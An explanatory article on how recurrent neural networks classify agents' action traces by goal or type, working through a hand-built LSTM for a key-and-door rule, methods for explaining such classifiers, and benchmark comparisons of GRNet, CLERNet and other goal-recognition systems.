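# Explaining recurrent neural network classifiers of agent behaviour

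## Action traces, recurrent networks and kinds of explanation

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers forward as its memory. It can learn to classify a record of an agent's actions, for example by the agent's goal or type. The agent may be a person playing a game, a robot or a piece of software. The output is a label or a list of probabilities, with no reasons given, and a person can learn very little from reading the network's thousands of weights. Researchers have tried to explain these classifications by analysing the trained network or by replacing it with something people can read, such as a small automaton, a logical formula or a list of rules.

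Papers on this topic often conflate why the classifier gave its answer with what rule the observed agent follows. These two questions can have quite different answers, even when the classifier is right every time.

### Traces, policies and two tasks

An action trace is the ordered sequence of actions (or observed states) that an agent produced. It can be complete or have gaps. In the usual formal version, given by Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, the agent carries out a full plan and the observer receives some of its actions in their original order. Actions can be missing at any position, so two neighbouring actions in the trace may have had any number of others between them. If the observer sees 6 of 20 actions, the observation percentage is 30.

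A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from its situation. A trace does not determine the policy that produced it, because an agent that flips a coin between two actions will sometimes leave the same trace as an agent that follows a strict rule. Some systems use policies to interpret traces. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025), for example, trains a set of policy networks and uses them to assess which goal fits the observations. A recurrent classifier instead maps the trace straight to a label and need not contain any model of how the agent chooses.

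Goal recognition means inferring from an agent's action trace which of several candidate goals it is pursuing. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) presents GRNet, which does this from action names alone, and distinguishes goal recognition from two related tasks. Activity recognition turns low-level data, such as accelerometer readings, into labels like "running" or "cooking". Plan recognition tries to recover both the goal and the full sequence of actions the agent has taken or will take to reach it.

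*Deep LSTM-Based Goal Recognition Models for Open-World Digital Games*, by Min, Mott and colleagues, describes a network for recognising players' goals in Crystal Island, an educational game in which pupils investigate a disease outbreak on a remote island. The data came from 137 eighth-grade pupils and contained 77,182 actions leading to 893 achieved goals. The network had to pick one of seven goals, such as speaking with the camp nurse or running a lab test on contaminated food. The researchers labelled each action with the next goal the player achieved, without asking players what they were trying to do. They point out that players sometimes reach a goal by accident while exploring. The "goal" in the training data is therefore the player's next achievement, which is often a reasonable proxy for what the player intended, but not always.

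Behaviour classification means inferring which agent, or which type of agent, produced a trace. Kolosnjaji, Zarras and colleagues did this for malware in *Deep Learning for Classification of Malware System Call Sequences*. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. The team ran malware in a closed environment, recorded its system calls, and trained a partly recurrent network to assign each recording to one of ten malware families. The labels were indirect here too, because the researchers clustered their samples by antivirus signature and used the ten largest clusters, 4,753 samples in all, as the families.

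Recurrent networks are still used for such tasks. In *GRAML*, Shamir and Mirsky (2025) train one to place traces that lead to the same goal close together, which lets the system learn to recognise a new goal from a single example trace.

### A key, a door and a three-state machine

The remaining ideas are easier to follow on a toy case. An agent can pick up a key (k) or open a door (d). It counts as careful if it never does d before the first k. It may also do other things, such as take a step (s), and these have no bearing on the verdict. (Without them the example would be almost too easy: over k and d alone, a trace is careful if it is empty or starts with k.)

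A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads the symbols in a trace. It accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, list the five parts of a DFA: a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of symbols, a function that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. Three states are enough for the careful agent, and the machine starts in "no key yet".

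| State | After k | After d | After any other action | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key yet | Has key | Rule broken | No key yet | Yes |
| Has key | Has key | Has key | Has key | Yes |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | No |

On the trace s, k, d, the machine stays in "no key yet" at s, moves to "has key" at k and remains there at d, so it accepts. On d, k, it moves to "rule broken" at d, and the later k does not change that. Gaps in a trace can cause errors. If the observer misses the k in s, k, d, the machine reads s, d and rejects an agent that followed the rule.

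Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time, with terms such as "eventually" and "not until". The version most relevant here is linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. Its operators include G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The formula φ U ψ is true if ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every earlier step.

A first attempt at the rule would be ¬d U k, "not d until k". This is slightly too strong, because U requires that k does eventually happen. An agent that wanders about and touches nothing would fail, though it has opened no door. The right operator is the weak until, W. Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP*, define φ W ψ as "either φ always holds, or φ U ψ". The rule is then

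¬d W k

and k need never occur. It turns out to be a standard pattern. Declare, a language for describing business processes through constraints, has a template called Precedence(a, b), which allows b only after a has happened, and its formula is ¬b W a. Put the key for a and the door for b and the careful agent drops out.

The table and the formula pick out exactly the same traces, and every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton in this sense. Chiariello and colleagues explain that the automaton can run over single actions, as the one above does, if we assume that exactly one action occurs at each step. However, some finite automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, a two-state DFA can check that an agent has picked up a key an even number of times, which no LTLf formula can express.

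### The recurrent update

A network computes with numbers, so each action must first become a vector. The simplest encoding, called one-hot, has one position per possible action, with a 1 for the action that occurred and 0 everywhere else. In the toy case, k becomes (1, 0, 0), d becomes (0, 1, 0) and s becomes (0, 0, 1). Kolosnjaji and colleagues needed 60 positions, one for each distinct system call in their data.

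Call the vector for the action at step t x(t). A plain recurrent network then computes

h(t) = tanh(W x(t) + R h(t−1) + b)

Here h(t) is the hidden state, the vector that the network carries from one step to the next and its only record of earlier steps. The matrix W multiplies the new action, the matrix R multiplies the previous hidden state, b is a vector of constants, and tanh maps every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The same W, R and b apply at every step, so one network can process traces of any length.

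Plain networks of this kind are hard to train on long traces. Training works backwards from the error at the end, and each step back multiplies the error signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about one ten-thousandth of the signal is left after 86 steps, which is roughly the average number of actions per goal in Crystal Island. Amado, Aires and colleagues (2018) note in *LSTM-Based Goal Recognition in Latent Space* that the signal decays or grows exponentially and that the network has difficulty learning links between distant events.

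### The LSTM, gate by gate

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997 to get round this. It keeps a second vector, the cell state c, alongside the hidden state h, and regulates the cell state with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another number, which controls how much of that number gets through. Gate values come from the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is close to 0 for very negative x and close to 1 for large x. These are the equations in a common form, which Chiari and colleagues also use. The dot is entry-by-entry multiplication, and both h and c start at zero.

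| Part | Equation | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | f(t) = σ(Wf x(t) + Rf h(t−1) + bf) | How much of the old cell value survives |
| Input gate | i(t) = σ(Wi x(t) + Ri h(t−1) + bi) | How much new content enters |
| Candidate | g(t) = tanh(Wg x(t) + Rg h(t−1) + bg) | What the new content would be |
| Cell state | c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t) | The updated memory |
| Output gate | o(t) = σ(Wo x(t) + Ro h(t−1) + bo) | How much of the memory shows |
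| Hidden state | h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t)) | What the gates at the next step, and the output layer, receive |

The original design had no forget gate; Schmidhuber and two other colleagues added it later so that a cell could reset itself. It seems to matter a lot. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant did significantly better, and the forget gate and the final tanh proved the most critical parts. (Their standard design also has "peepholes", through which the gates read the cell state directly. The equations above leave these out.)

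### One memory cell by hand

A single cell can record that the agent has the key. In this example, the forget gate has a constant of 6 and its other weights are 0, so it always equals σ(6), about 0.9975. The input gate has a constant of −6 and a weight of 12 on k, so it equals σ(6) when the agent picks up the key and σ(−6), about 0.0025, at every other action. The candidate is always very nearly 1. The trace s, k, s, d gives the following.

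| Action | Forget gate | Input gate | Cell value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| k | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | 1.00 |
| s | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |
| d | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |

The cell's value jumps from roughly 0 to 1 at the key and stays there, much as the DFA moves to "has key" and stays there. The match is only approximate, partly because the DFA has one state for an agent with a key while the network has a range of values. The gates also never quite reach 0 or 1, so a little is added to the cell at every step, and an agent that walks for 300 steps without touching a key will bring the cell to about 0.5. A second k adds another 1, taking the cell to about 2, unless a negative weight on the cell's own previous output closes the input gate once the agent has the key.

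A bigger problem with the design is that this cell also stands at 1 after d, k, although that agent broke the rule. The network needs another cell to record broken rules, with an input gate that opens at d only if the key cell was near 0 just before. Recurrent weights make this possible. The new cell's input gate can have a constant of −6, a weight of 12 on d and a weight of −20 on the key cell's previous output, with everything else as before and both output gates near 1. If the agent reaches the door without a key, the sum inside σ is about 6 and the gate opens. If it has a key, the key cell's previous output is tanh(1), about 0.76, so the sum falls to about −9 and the gate stays shut.

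### From the last hidden state to a probability

An output layer turns the last hidden state into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes the probability of "careful" is

p(careful) = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

where A is the score for "careful" and B the score for "careless". Suppose that B is fixed at 0 and that A is 4 minus 10 times the output of the broken-rule cell. For s, k, s, d that output is close to 0, so A is about 4 and the probability of "careful" is 0.98. For d, k the output is about 0.76, A is about −3.6, and the probability falls to 0.03. Min and colleagues use the same kind of layer on the last output of their LSTM, with seven scores for the seven goals.

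In practice the weights start out random, and training adjusts them using traces with known labels. For each trace, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If d, k is labelled "careless", the hand-built network has a loss of about 0.03 on it; if the trace were mislabelled "careful", the loss would be about 3.6. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times over the whole set of traces.

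The forget gate keeps the error signal from fading as it travels back through the sequence. In the equations of Greff and colleagues, the error that reaches a cell from the following step is multiplied by that step's forget gate. With a forget gate of 0.9975 at each step, about 81 per cent of the signal along this path remains after 86 steps, compared with about a ten-thousandth for a factor of 0.9.

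The loss function also affects what the network learns. Shvo and colleagues weighted every prefix of every trace equally when they trained their LSTM, so it had to predict the goal after every action, not just the last. A network trained this way will tend to favour early clues, even weak ones.

Training supplies only traces and labels, not the rule "not d until k", and any weights that produce a low loss are acceptable. Training also doesn't force the network to store one fact in one cell, the way the hand-built version does.

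### One decision or the whole classifier

An explanation can concern a single decision or the whole classifier. For a single decision, a common form is an attribution, which gives each input event a number measuring how much it moved the network's output. The crudest of several ways to compute this number is to delete the event and run the network again. On the sequence d, k, deleting d raises the hand-built network's probability of "careful" from 0.03 to 0.98, while deleting k leaves it at 0.03. This method therefore attributes the classification entirely to d, the door event.

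Another form is the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to a trace that would have changed the classifier's answer. Shvo and colleagues measure the change by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed. For d, k the distance is one, and the edit can be deleting the door, putting a key in front of it, or replacing it with a step. These are all correct counterfactuals, but they suggest different accounts of what went wrong.

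An explanation of the whole classifier has to cover traces it hasn't yet been given. The three-state table and the formula ¬d W k both do this for the careful agent. A partial explanation can also be useful. Shvo and colleagues derived a necessary condition from an automaton that recognises Crystal Island players on their way to talk to a character called Ford. The automaton accepts only traces in which the player at some point talks to Ford or moves to the sitting area. This condition rules out many traces, although meeting it doesn't guarantee acceptance.

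### Post hoc or readable by design

A post hoc explanation is computed for a network after it has been trained. Attributions for an LSTM are post hoc, and so is a surrogate, which is a simpler, readable model built to imitate a trained network. The alternative is to classify with a model that is readable by design. Shvo and colleagues, for instance, learn automata directly from labelled traces, without a network.

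A DFA diagram that a researcher extracted from an LSTM is a hypothesis about the LSTM and may be wrong. If the DFA is itself the classifier, the same diagram describes the classifier exactly, though a DFA with hundreds of states is too large to read in practice.

A classifier can also produce its own post hoc explanations. Gusmão and colleagues asked large language models to recognise goals and to print their scores before their reasoning. They treat the reasoning as a post hoc rationale, because text written after the scores cannot have influenced them.

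### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is how often a model gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often a surrogate gives the same answer as the network it explains. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 traces with two possible labels, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95. The surrogate's own accuracy can range from 85 to 95 per cent, depending on how many of the five disagreements fall on traces the network got right.

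In the careful-agent example, the formula ¬d W k classifies all 100 traces correctly by definition. Its fidelity as a surrogate for the network is only 90 per cent, because it disagrees with the network on the ten traces that the network misclassified. A surrogate explains its network less well to the extent that it corrects the network's errors, and those errors are usually the decisions people most want explained.

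Fidelity also depends on which traces the researcher tests. The three-state DFA agrees with the hand-built network on every trace of up to fifty actions, so a researcher who tested only those traces would report a fidelity of 100 per cent. But if an agent wanders for 300 steps and then opens a door without a key, the DFA rejects the trace, while the network gives "careful" a probability of about 0.97. This happens because the leak has by then raised the key cell far enough to hold the broken-rule gate nearly shut.

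### Explaining the classifier, describing the agent

Suppose that all the careful agents in a training set run the same software, which always starts with a step, and that the careless agents never start with one. A network can then reach perfect accuracy by responding to the first action alone. If it does, the correct explanation of the classifier is "the trace began with s", even though the correct description of the agents is still "not d until k". Someone deciding whether to trust the network needs this explanation, because the network will mislabel a careful agent that starts with k. The explanation doesn't help someone who wants to know how the agents behave around doors.

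Fidelity will not reveal the difference, because the formula ¬d W k agrees with the network every time on these data and would pass as a perfect surrogate. Only traces for which the habit and the rule predict different outputs, such as k, d or s, d, can show which of them the network's output depends on.

Real classifiers, including readable ones, can rely on facts about agents' behaviour that they don't represent. In one of Shvo and colleagues' examples, simulated agents walk through an office building, always by a shortest route. The automaton for the goal "leave the building" assigns that goal to an agent as soon as it passes a certain hallway, unless the agent started at the exit. This is correct because, for agents starting from either office, the hallway lies only on shortest routes to the exit. But the automaton doesn't include the assumption that agents take shortest routes, and it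 would misclassify an agent that took a detour through the hallway on its way somewhere else.

The malware automata are a more serious case. One of them, limited to five states, recognises an Android malware family called DroidDream. According to the counterfactual for one rejected trace, the automaton would have accepted it if the call getuid32 had appeared in place of writev. But getuid32 returns the ID of the user a program is running as, writev writes out data, and ordinary programs routinely make both calls. The counterfactual is accurate about the automaton but reveals almost nothing about what DroidDream does to a phone.

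## Benchmark tests of how well recurrent networks recognise behaviour

Researchers have measured the accuracy of recurrent classifiers far more thoroughly than they have explained the classifiers' answers. In a typical benchmark, they generate traces for known goals, hide some of the actions, and count how often the network picks the right goal from a list. On six standard planning problems, one of the best networks is right about 94 per cent of the time with complete traces and about 66 per cent of the time with 30 per cent of the actions visible. Whether this network beats other methods depends on the task, and in one case on how the researchers score ties.

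### Early results, 2016 to 2020

Min and colleagues published an LSTM for Crystal Island in 2016, two years after a version that used a network without memory. Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, pointed out that this work relied on hand-designed input features and included no systematic comparison with planning-based methods. A planning-based recogniser measures how well the observed actions fit an efficient plan for each candidate goal, using a model of what each action requires and changes. For example, if someone has walked past the turning to the shop, the shop becomes a less likely destination.

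Amado and colleagues tested an LSTM in 2018 on pictures of puzzles, such as sliding tiles and the Tower of Hanoi. A separate network compressed each picture into 36 binary values. The LSTM read the sequence of compressed pictures and predicted the 36 values of the picture the player was aiming for. With half of the states visible, it was right on every test problem in all six puzzle sets, but each set had at most six problems, so a single error would have lowered the accuracy on that set by about 17 percentage points or more.

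One planning-based method compared with the LSTM scored 100 per cent on a tile puzzle with only a tenth of the states visible by returning all six candidate goals as equally likely, whereas the LSTM always returned a single goal.

Every goal in that test had appeared in the training data. The LSTM got none of 150 problems right when the goals were new. Its "reconstruction accuracy" on these problems was between 49 and 58 per cent. If this is the share of the 36 values that it got right, it did little better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

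Maynard and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict which of five destinations an agent was heading for on maps from the game StarCraft. It did well, but a convolutional network, which treats the path as a picture, did better. They also tried an LSTM on four other benchmarks, including cooking and network intrusion, where it took longer to train than a plain network and gave no significant gain. Their overall result, that deep learning beats planning-based recognition, is therefore mostly about networks that aren't recurrent.

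They also suggest a less impressive explanation for this, which is that the program that generated the paths tended to choose similar routes to a given goal, even when others were just as short, and the networks learned this pattern. Maynard and colleagues argue that this is an advantage in practice because people also have habits. That seems reasonable, but the benchmark did not test the networks on human behaviour.

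The LSTM did worst in Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru (2020), *Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques*. They compared it with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and with LGR, a planning-based recogniser described below. In one task, the agent spelled one of two words with lettered blocks, and one word was the goal 80 per cent of the time. The LSTM scored 79 per cent whether it received 10 or 70 per cent of the actions, while XGBoost reached 97 per cent. A classifier that ignored the trace and always named the more common word would do about as well as the LSTM, and the researchers concluded that the LSTM had learned to do something like this.

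On a delivery task with ten goals and 70 per cent of the actions visible, the LSTM scored 49 per cent and LGR 69 per cent. Packages can be delivered in many orders, which may make it hard to learn from sequences. The LSTM scored highest in some comparisons, such as a five-word version of the block task, where it scored 78 per cent and the other two methods each scored 64. Borrajo and colleagues hadn't tuned the LSTM to each task, so these results may understate what an LSTM can do. However, neither longer training nor a larger hidden state helped much on the ten-goal delivery task.

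### How GRNet turns action names into a goal

These LSTMs could recognise only the goals they had been trained on. GRNet, a network by Chiari and colleagues that takes only action names as input, partly avoids this limit by predicting individual facts and assembling them into goals. One network can then handle any list of candidate goals made up of facts it has been trained on.

The worked example for GRNet comes from Blocksworld, in which an agent builds stacks by moving one block at a time. The agent can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. With 22 blocks, there are 968 possible actions and 506 possible facts, such as "C is on B" or "F is on the table". GRNet works in five steps.

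1. An embedding layer replaces each action with a vector. In the one-hot encoding described earlier, every action is equally different from every other. Here training sets the numbers, so actions with similar roles can end up with similar vectors.
2. An LSTM reads the vectors in order and produces a hidden state after each.
3. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and takes the weighted average. (Whether these weights explain the network's answers is a question for perturbation tests.)
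4. An output layer turns the average into 506 scores between 0 and 1, one for how likely each fact is to be part of the goal.
5. For each candidate goal, GRNet adds up the scores of its facts. It picks the goal with the highest total.

Suppose the observer sees the agent pick up C, stack C on B and pick up F. The first candidate goal is "F on C, C on B" and the second is "G on H, H on F". Chiari and colleagues use these scores as an illustration:

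| Candidate goal | First fact | Second fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F on C, C on B | 0.017 | 1.000 | 1.017 |
| G on H, H on F | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

GRNet picks the first goal. Because the total is a simple sum, it is easy to see that the deciding fact was "C on B", which the agent had already made true. "F on C", which a person might guess from seeing the agent pick up F, contributes almost nothing. The sum doesn't show which actions produced the score of 1.000, although "stack C on B" is the obvious candidate.

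### GRNet against a planning-based recogniser

The GRNet tests mainly compared GRNet with LGR, which uses landmarks, or things that must happen in every plan for a goal. To get F onto C, for instance, the agent must at some point be holding F. LGR scores each candidate goal by how many of its landmarks the trace has reached, and gives more weight to landmarks that few other candidates share. It needs no training, but it needs a model of the actions and the starting state, neither of which GRNet receives.

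Chiari and colleagues used six standard planning domains. For each one they generated random problems, solved them with a planner called LPG, and kept a random 30 to 70 per cent of the actions in each plan. This gave 55,000 training examples per domain. The test traces came from a different planner, LAMA. The table shows the percentage of goals each system recognised. One of the systems combines LGR and GRNet by rescaling their scores and adding them.

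| Domain | LGR, 30% of plan | GRNet, 30% | Combined, 30% | LGR, full plan | GRNet, full | Combined, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 38.9 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| Depots | 47.5 | 59.8 | 71.9 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| Driverlog | 41.3 | 65.4 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
| Logistics | 55.5 | 68.8 | 77.6 | 90.1 | 93.9 | 99.2 |
| Satellite | 74.0 | 75.1 | 85.5 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
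| Zenotravel | 49.7 | 76.9 | 85.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.6 |

With 30 per cent of the plan, GRNet leads in every domain, by 1 point in Satellite and 27 in Zenotravel. (Chiari and colleagues reported Zenotravel figures of 77.0 and 47.9 in their 2022 preprint, which used different test problems and a more lenient scoring rule.) These scores are well above chance. In Blocksworld, for example, each problem has about 20 candidate goals, so a random guess would be right about 5 per cent of the time.

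With the full plan, GRNet's lead over LGR nearly disappears and depends on how ties are scored. If a system returns several goals with the same top score and the right one is among them, it receives a fraction of a point in the table, such as a half for two goals or a third for three. LGR ties fairly often. If every tie that includes the right goal counts as a success, LGR's score for full Blocksworld plans rises from 88.6 to 98.5, while GRNet's rises from 92.0 to 92.2, and LGR leads in five of the six domains.

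Full plans are also an odd test of goal recognition, because the agent has achieved its goal by the end. A program with a model of the actions and the starting state could simulate the plan and check which candidate goal had been achieved, without inferring what the agent was trying to do. By that standard, 92 per cent is not especially impressive, though GRNet works without such a model. The results for partial plans are better evidence that the network has learned something useful about how agents pursue goals.

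The combined system outperforms both GRNet and LGR at every level of observation. In Depots, with 30 per cent of the plan observed, it scores 12 points higher than GRNet and 24 higher than LGR. GRNet and LGR must therefore often fail on different problems, and the planning model must contain information that GRNet hasn't learned from 55,000 examples.

GRNet does worse when the candidate goals are similar. On an older and smaller set of Satellite problems, with 70 per cent of the actions visible, GRNet scored 84.5 per cent and LGR scored 93.4 per cent. Chiari and colleagues attributed most of GRNet's errors to very similar candidate goals. But GRNet is faster, taking an average of 0.06 seconds per problem, compared with 1.16 seconds for LGR.

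### How much training data it needs

Chiari and colleagues retrained GRNet on parts of the Satellite data. With a fifth of the examples, its accuracy was below 40 per cent even when it received 70 per cent of each plan, compared with 96 per cent when it was trained on all of them. Doubling the full training set improved accuracy only slightly, so 55,000 examples seem to be about enough for that domain.

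In other domains the effect of the amount of training data is less regular. Olivato, Chiari and colleagues, in *Regularised Loss Function for Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, trained GRNet on 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the examples. In Logistics, with 30 per cent of the plan visible, accuracy was 21.0 per cent with 70 per cent of the examples and 61.1 per cent with 80 per cent.

Changing the loss function reversed most of this collapse, so a shortage of data can't be the only cause. GRNet's standard loss sums the errors over all possible facts. Early in training, a goal with 16 facts therefore counts about four times as much as a goal with 4, and the network mostly learns the long goals first. Olivato and colleagues divided each example's loss by the number of facts in its goal. On the same 70 per cent of the data, accuracy rose from 21.0 to 59.5 per cent.

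Some of their other figures suggest that accuracy varies a good deal by chance between training runs. With the standard loss and 30 per cent of the plan visible, accuracy on Zenotravel was 76.7 per cent after training on 70 per cent of the data and 70.7 per cent after training on 90 per cent. The extra data is unlikely to have made the network worse. If two runs of the same system can differ by six points, a lead of two or three points over another system is weak evidence that it is better, unless the researchers repeated the training.

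### CLERNet and answers after every action

GRNet gives one answer for each trace, but a robot working beside a person, or a program watching for intruders, needs an answer while the agent is still acting. Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2025) built CLERNet for this purpose in *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning*. It receives every action from the start and updates its answer after each one.

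The main difficulty is deciding how to label the network's training data. Serina and colleagues report that the simplest method, labelling every action in a plan with the agent's whole goal, doesn't work well. Many actions serve only part of a goal, and the researchers used causal links to work out which part. An action has a causal link to a later one if it makes something true that the later action needs, and nothing in between undoes it.

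In their example, the goal is to have B on A and D on C. At the start, A is sitting on C. The plan has six actions:

1. Unstack A from C.
2. Put A down.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on A.
5. Pick up D.
6. Stack D on C.

The fourth action achieves "B on A", so that fact is its label. The second and third actions make the fourth possible, so they get the same label. The fifth and sixth get "D on C". The first action serves both parts of the goal, because it leads to A being on the table and uncovers C. Serina and colleagues tried two ways of labelling such actions. "Cumulative" labelling gives the action both facts. "Proximity" labelling gives it only the label of the nearest later action that depends on it, here "B on A".

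After each action, the LSTM scores every possible goal fact, and CLERNet adds these scores to a running total for each fact. Two hand-written rules adjust the totals. One gives a small bonus to facts that were true at the start. The other applies when a fact's score passes a threshold, and resets the totals of any incompatible facts to zero unless they have passed the threshold too. For example, once the agent stacks B on A, a rival goal that needs D on A loses whatever support it had.

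The tests use two measures. *Ranked first* is the share of actions after which the system's top answer is correct. *Convergence* counts only the last unbroken run of correct answers, so it measures how early the system settles on the right goal. Suppose a plan has six actions, and the system is right after the first, wrong after the second and third, and right from the fourth onwards. Ranked first is then 4/6 and convergence is 3/6.

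These are the averages over the same six domains, in per cent. ORL is a planning-based system that also answers after every action.

| System | Ranked first | Convergence | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 52.9 | 51.1 | 920 ms |
| GRNet | 57.1 | 50.9 | 6 ms |
| CLERNet, cumulative labels | 59.4 | 54.8 | 6 ms |
| CLERNet, proximity labels | 59.8 | 56.0 | 6 ms |

CLERNet's advantage over ORL in accuracy is modest, and ORL does better in Satellite. CLERNet's advantage in speed is much larger. An agent that acts every half-second would act again before ORL produced a result.

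Unlike GRNet, CLERNet is also given the starting state and the list of facts that exclude each other. Serina and colleagues tested the proximity version with both rules removed. It then averaged 58.0 on ranked first and 54.4 on convergence across the six domains. Without the extra information, it therefore keeps about two thirds of its lead over GRNet in convergence, but only about a third in ranked first.

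The score of around 60, which is lower than the figures for full plans, includes answers given after one or two actions, when several goals may be equally plausible. It's hard to say how close 60 is to the best achievable score without knowing how many early answers were impossible to get right.

### Reinforcement learning, language models and diffusion

Serina and colleagues also compared CLERNet with GRAQL, which uses reinforcement learning. For each candidate goal, GRAQL learns by trial and error how useful each action is in each state and records this in a table. It then picks the goal whose table best fits the trace.

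On ten problems with five or six blocks and four candidate goals, GRAQL scored 82.9 per cent on both ranked first and convergence, while CLERNet scored 48.8 and 47.5 per cent. On ten problems with 8 to 11 blocks and 20 candidates, CLERNet scored 48.8 and 32.5 per cent, and GRAQL scored zero on both measures. Random guessing would get about 5 per cent, so GRAQL's tables had evidently failed to learn anything useful. Learning them still took over an hour per problem on average, compared with seven seconds for the small problems.

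So GRAQL is much better where its tables are small enough to learn, and useless on larger problems. This may be a weakness of tables more than of reinforcement learning. Nageris and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks, one policy for each goal, and report better results than GRAQL. They did not compare their method with a recurrent classifier, so their results don't show which is better.

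The evidence on language models has a similar gap, because Gusmão and colleagues compared four of them with a landmark method but not with a recurrent network. They gave each model a description of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and a partial trace, with no training on the task. Two of their domains, Blocksworld and Driverlog, also appear in the GRNet tests. For their headline accuracy, they count a returned set of goals as correct if it includes the right one, but they also report a precision figure that divides the credit among tied goals, as the GRNet table does. The best of the four models was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI.

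| Domain and share of plan | Landmark method, language-model study | GPT-OSS-20B | LGR, GRNet study | GRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 30% | 51.0 | 32.5 | 38.9 | 52.4 |
| Blocksworld, full | 85.7 | 94.7 | 88.6 | 92.0 |
| Driverlog, 30% | 52.0 | 48.4 | 41.3 | 65.4 |
| Driverlog, full | 90.5 | 100.0 | 89.9 | 90.8 |

GRNet and GPT-OSS-20B were tested on different problems, as the two landmark columns show, so their scores can't be compared directly, but each can be compared with the landmark method in its own study. With 30 per cent of the plan, GRNet scores well above the landmark method and GPT-OSS-20B scores below it. With the full plan, GPT-OSS-20B scores about 9 points above the landmark method and GRNet at most 4 points above it.

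The language model's poor performance on partial plans may be partly due to the prompt, which didn't mention that actions could be missing. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B detected that the listed actions could not form a continuous sequence and gave every goal the same score, which was reasonable given the prompt. A fair test would state in the prompt that actions may be missing and use the same problems for both systems.

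The best comparison with a newer method concerns physical movement. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into a plausible path to each candidate goal. The system steers these paths towards the observed positions and then identifies which goals fit best. Anschel and Keren tested it against a recurrent classifier with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTM cells but have fewer gates. They trained both systems on the same paths, five times each. The figures are the percentage of moments at which the system's top choice was right.

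| Task | Recurrent classifier | WoRD |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, three goals | 88.4 | 84.6 |
| Simulation, four goals | 82.9 | 82.4 |
| Simulation, four goals, long ambiguous starts | 67.8 | 78.2 |
| Vehicles at roundabouts | 63.4 | 71.3 |
| Pedestrians at intersections | 57.1 | 65.7 |

The recurrent network does as well or better when paths to different goals separate early. It does worse when the paths stay together for a long time, as on a roundabout, where vehicles follow the same arc until they turn off.

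Anschel and Keren argue that the network commits to one exit too soon. They report that at 48.4 per cent of moments on roundabouts, it gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 92 per cent, against 14.1 per cent of moments for WoRD. The 48.4 per cent figure doesn't fit with the table, because if the network's top choice was right at 63.4 per cent of moments, it can't have been wrong at more than 36.6 per cent. Another of their measures supports the same argument without this problem. In the worst tenth of cases, the network gave the true exit an average probability of 0.05, compared with 0.34 for WoRD.

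The standard loss rewards a recurrent network for putting all the probability on the labelled goal, and this has been blamed for the network's overconfidence. But over many traces the same loss also penalises overconfidence. If half of the vehicles on a stretch of road take each of two exits, the loss is lowest when the network gives each exit 50 per cent. The network may be overconfident because it has too few paths to learn from and fits details that happen to distinguish them.

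### What a high score leaves open

Apart from the roundabout and intersection data, all of the traces in the comparisons since 2018 came from planners or simulations. The choice of planner doesn't seem to matter much, since Chiari and colleagues report very similar results for plans from LPG and LAMA in the preprint. But both programs produce plans that lead steadily to a fixed goal, with no forgetting or changes of mind. The gaps in the GRNet traces are also random, whereas a real observer tends to miss particular things, such as whatever happens behind a door. None of these comparisons used traces from agents run by language models, so they provide no direct evidence about how well a recurrent network would classify those.

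GRNet is also limited to actions and facts fixed in advance. It has no vector for an action that was absent from training and no output for a new fact. It can accept a new combination of familiar facts as a goal, which the puzzle network couldn't do, but adding a 23rd block would mean retraining it. LGR would need only a new problem description.

A shortcut like the careful agents' habit of starting with a step can also produce a perfect benchmark score. Borrajo and colleagues built a banking task in which customers either bought a house or paid for their children's college. They began every house-buying trace with an extra action, opening a savings account, which did not bring the purchase closer. XGBoost then scored 100 per cent with only a tenth of each trace visible, almost certainly because of the planted action. The LSTM did not learn the shortcut and stayed at 80 per cent, the share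 of traces with the more common goal. The researchers knew about this shortcut because they had planted it, but a similar one in recorded behaviour could go unnoticed.

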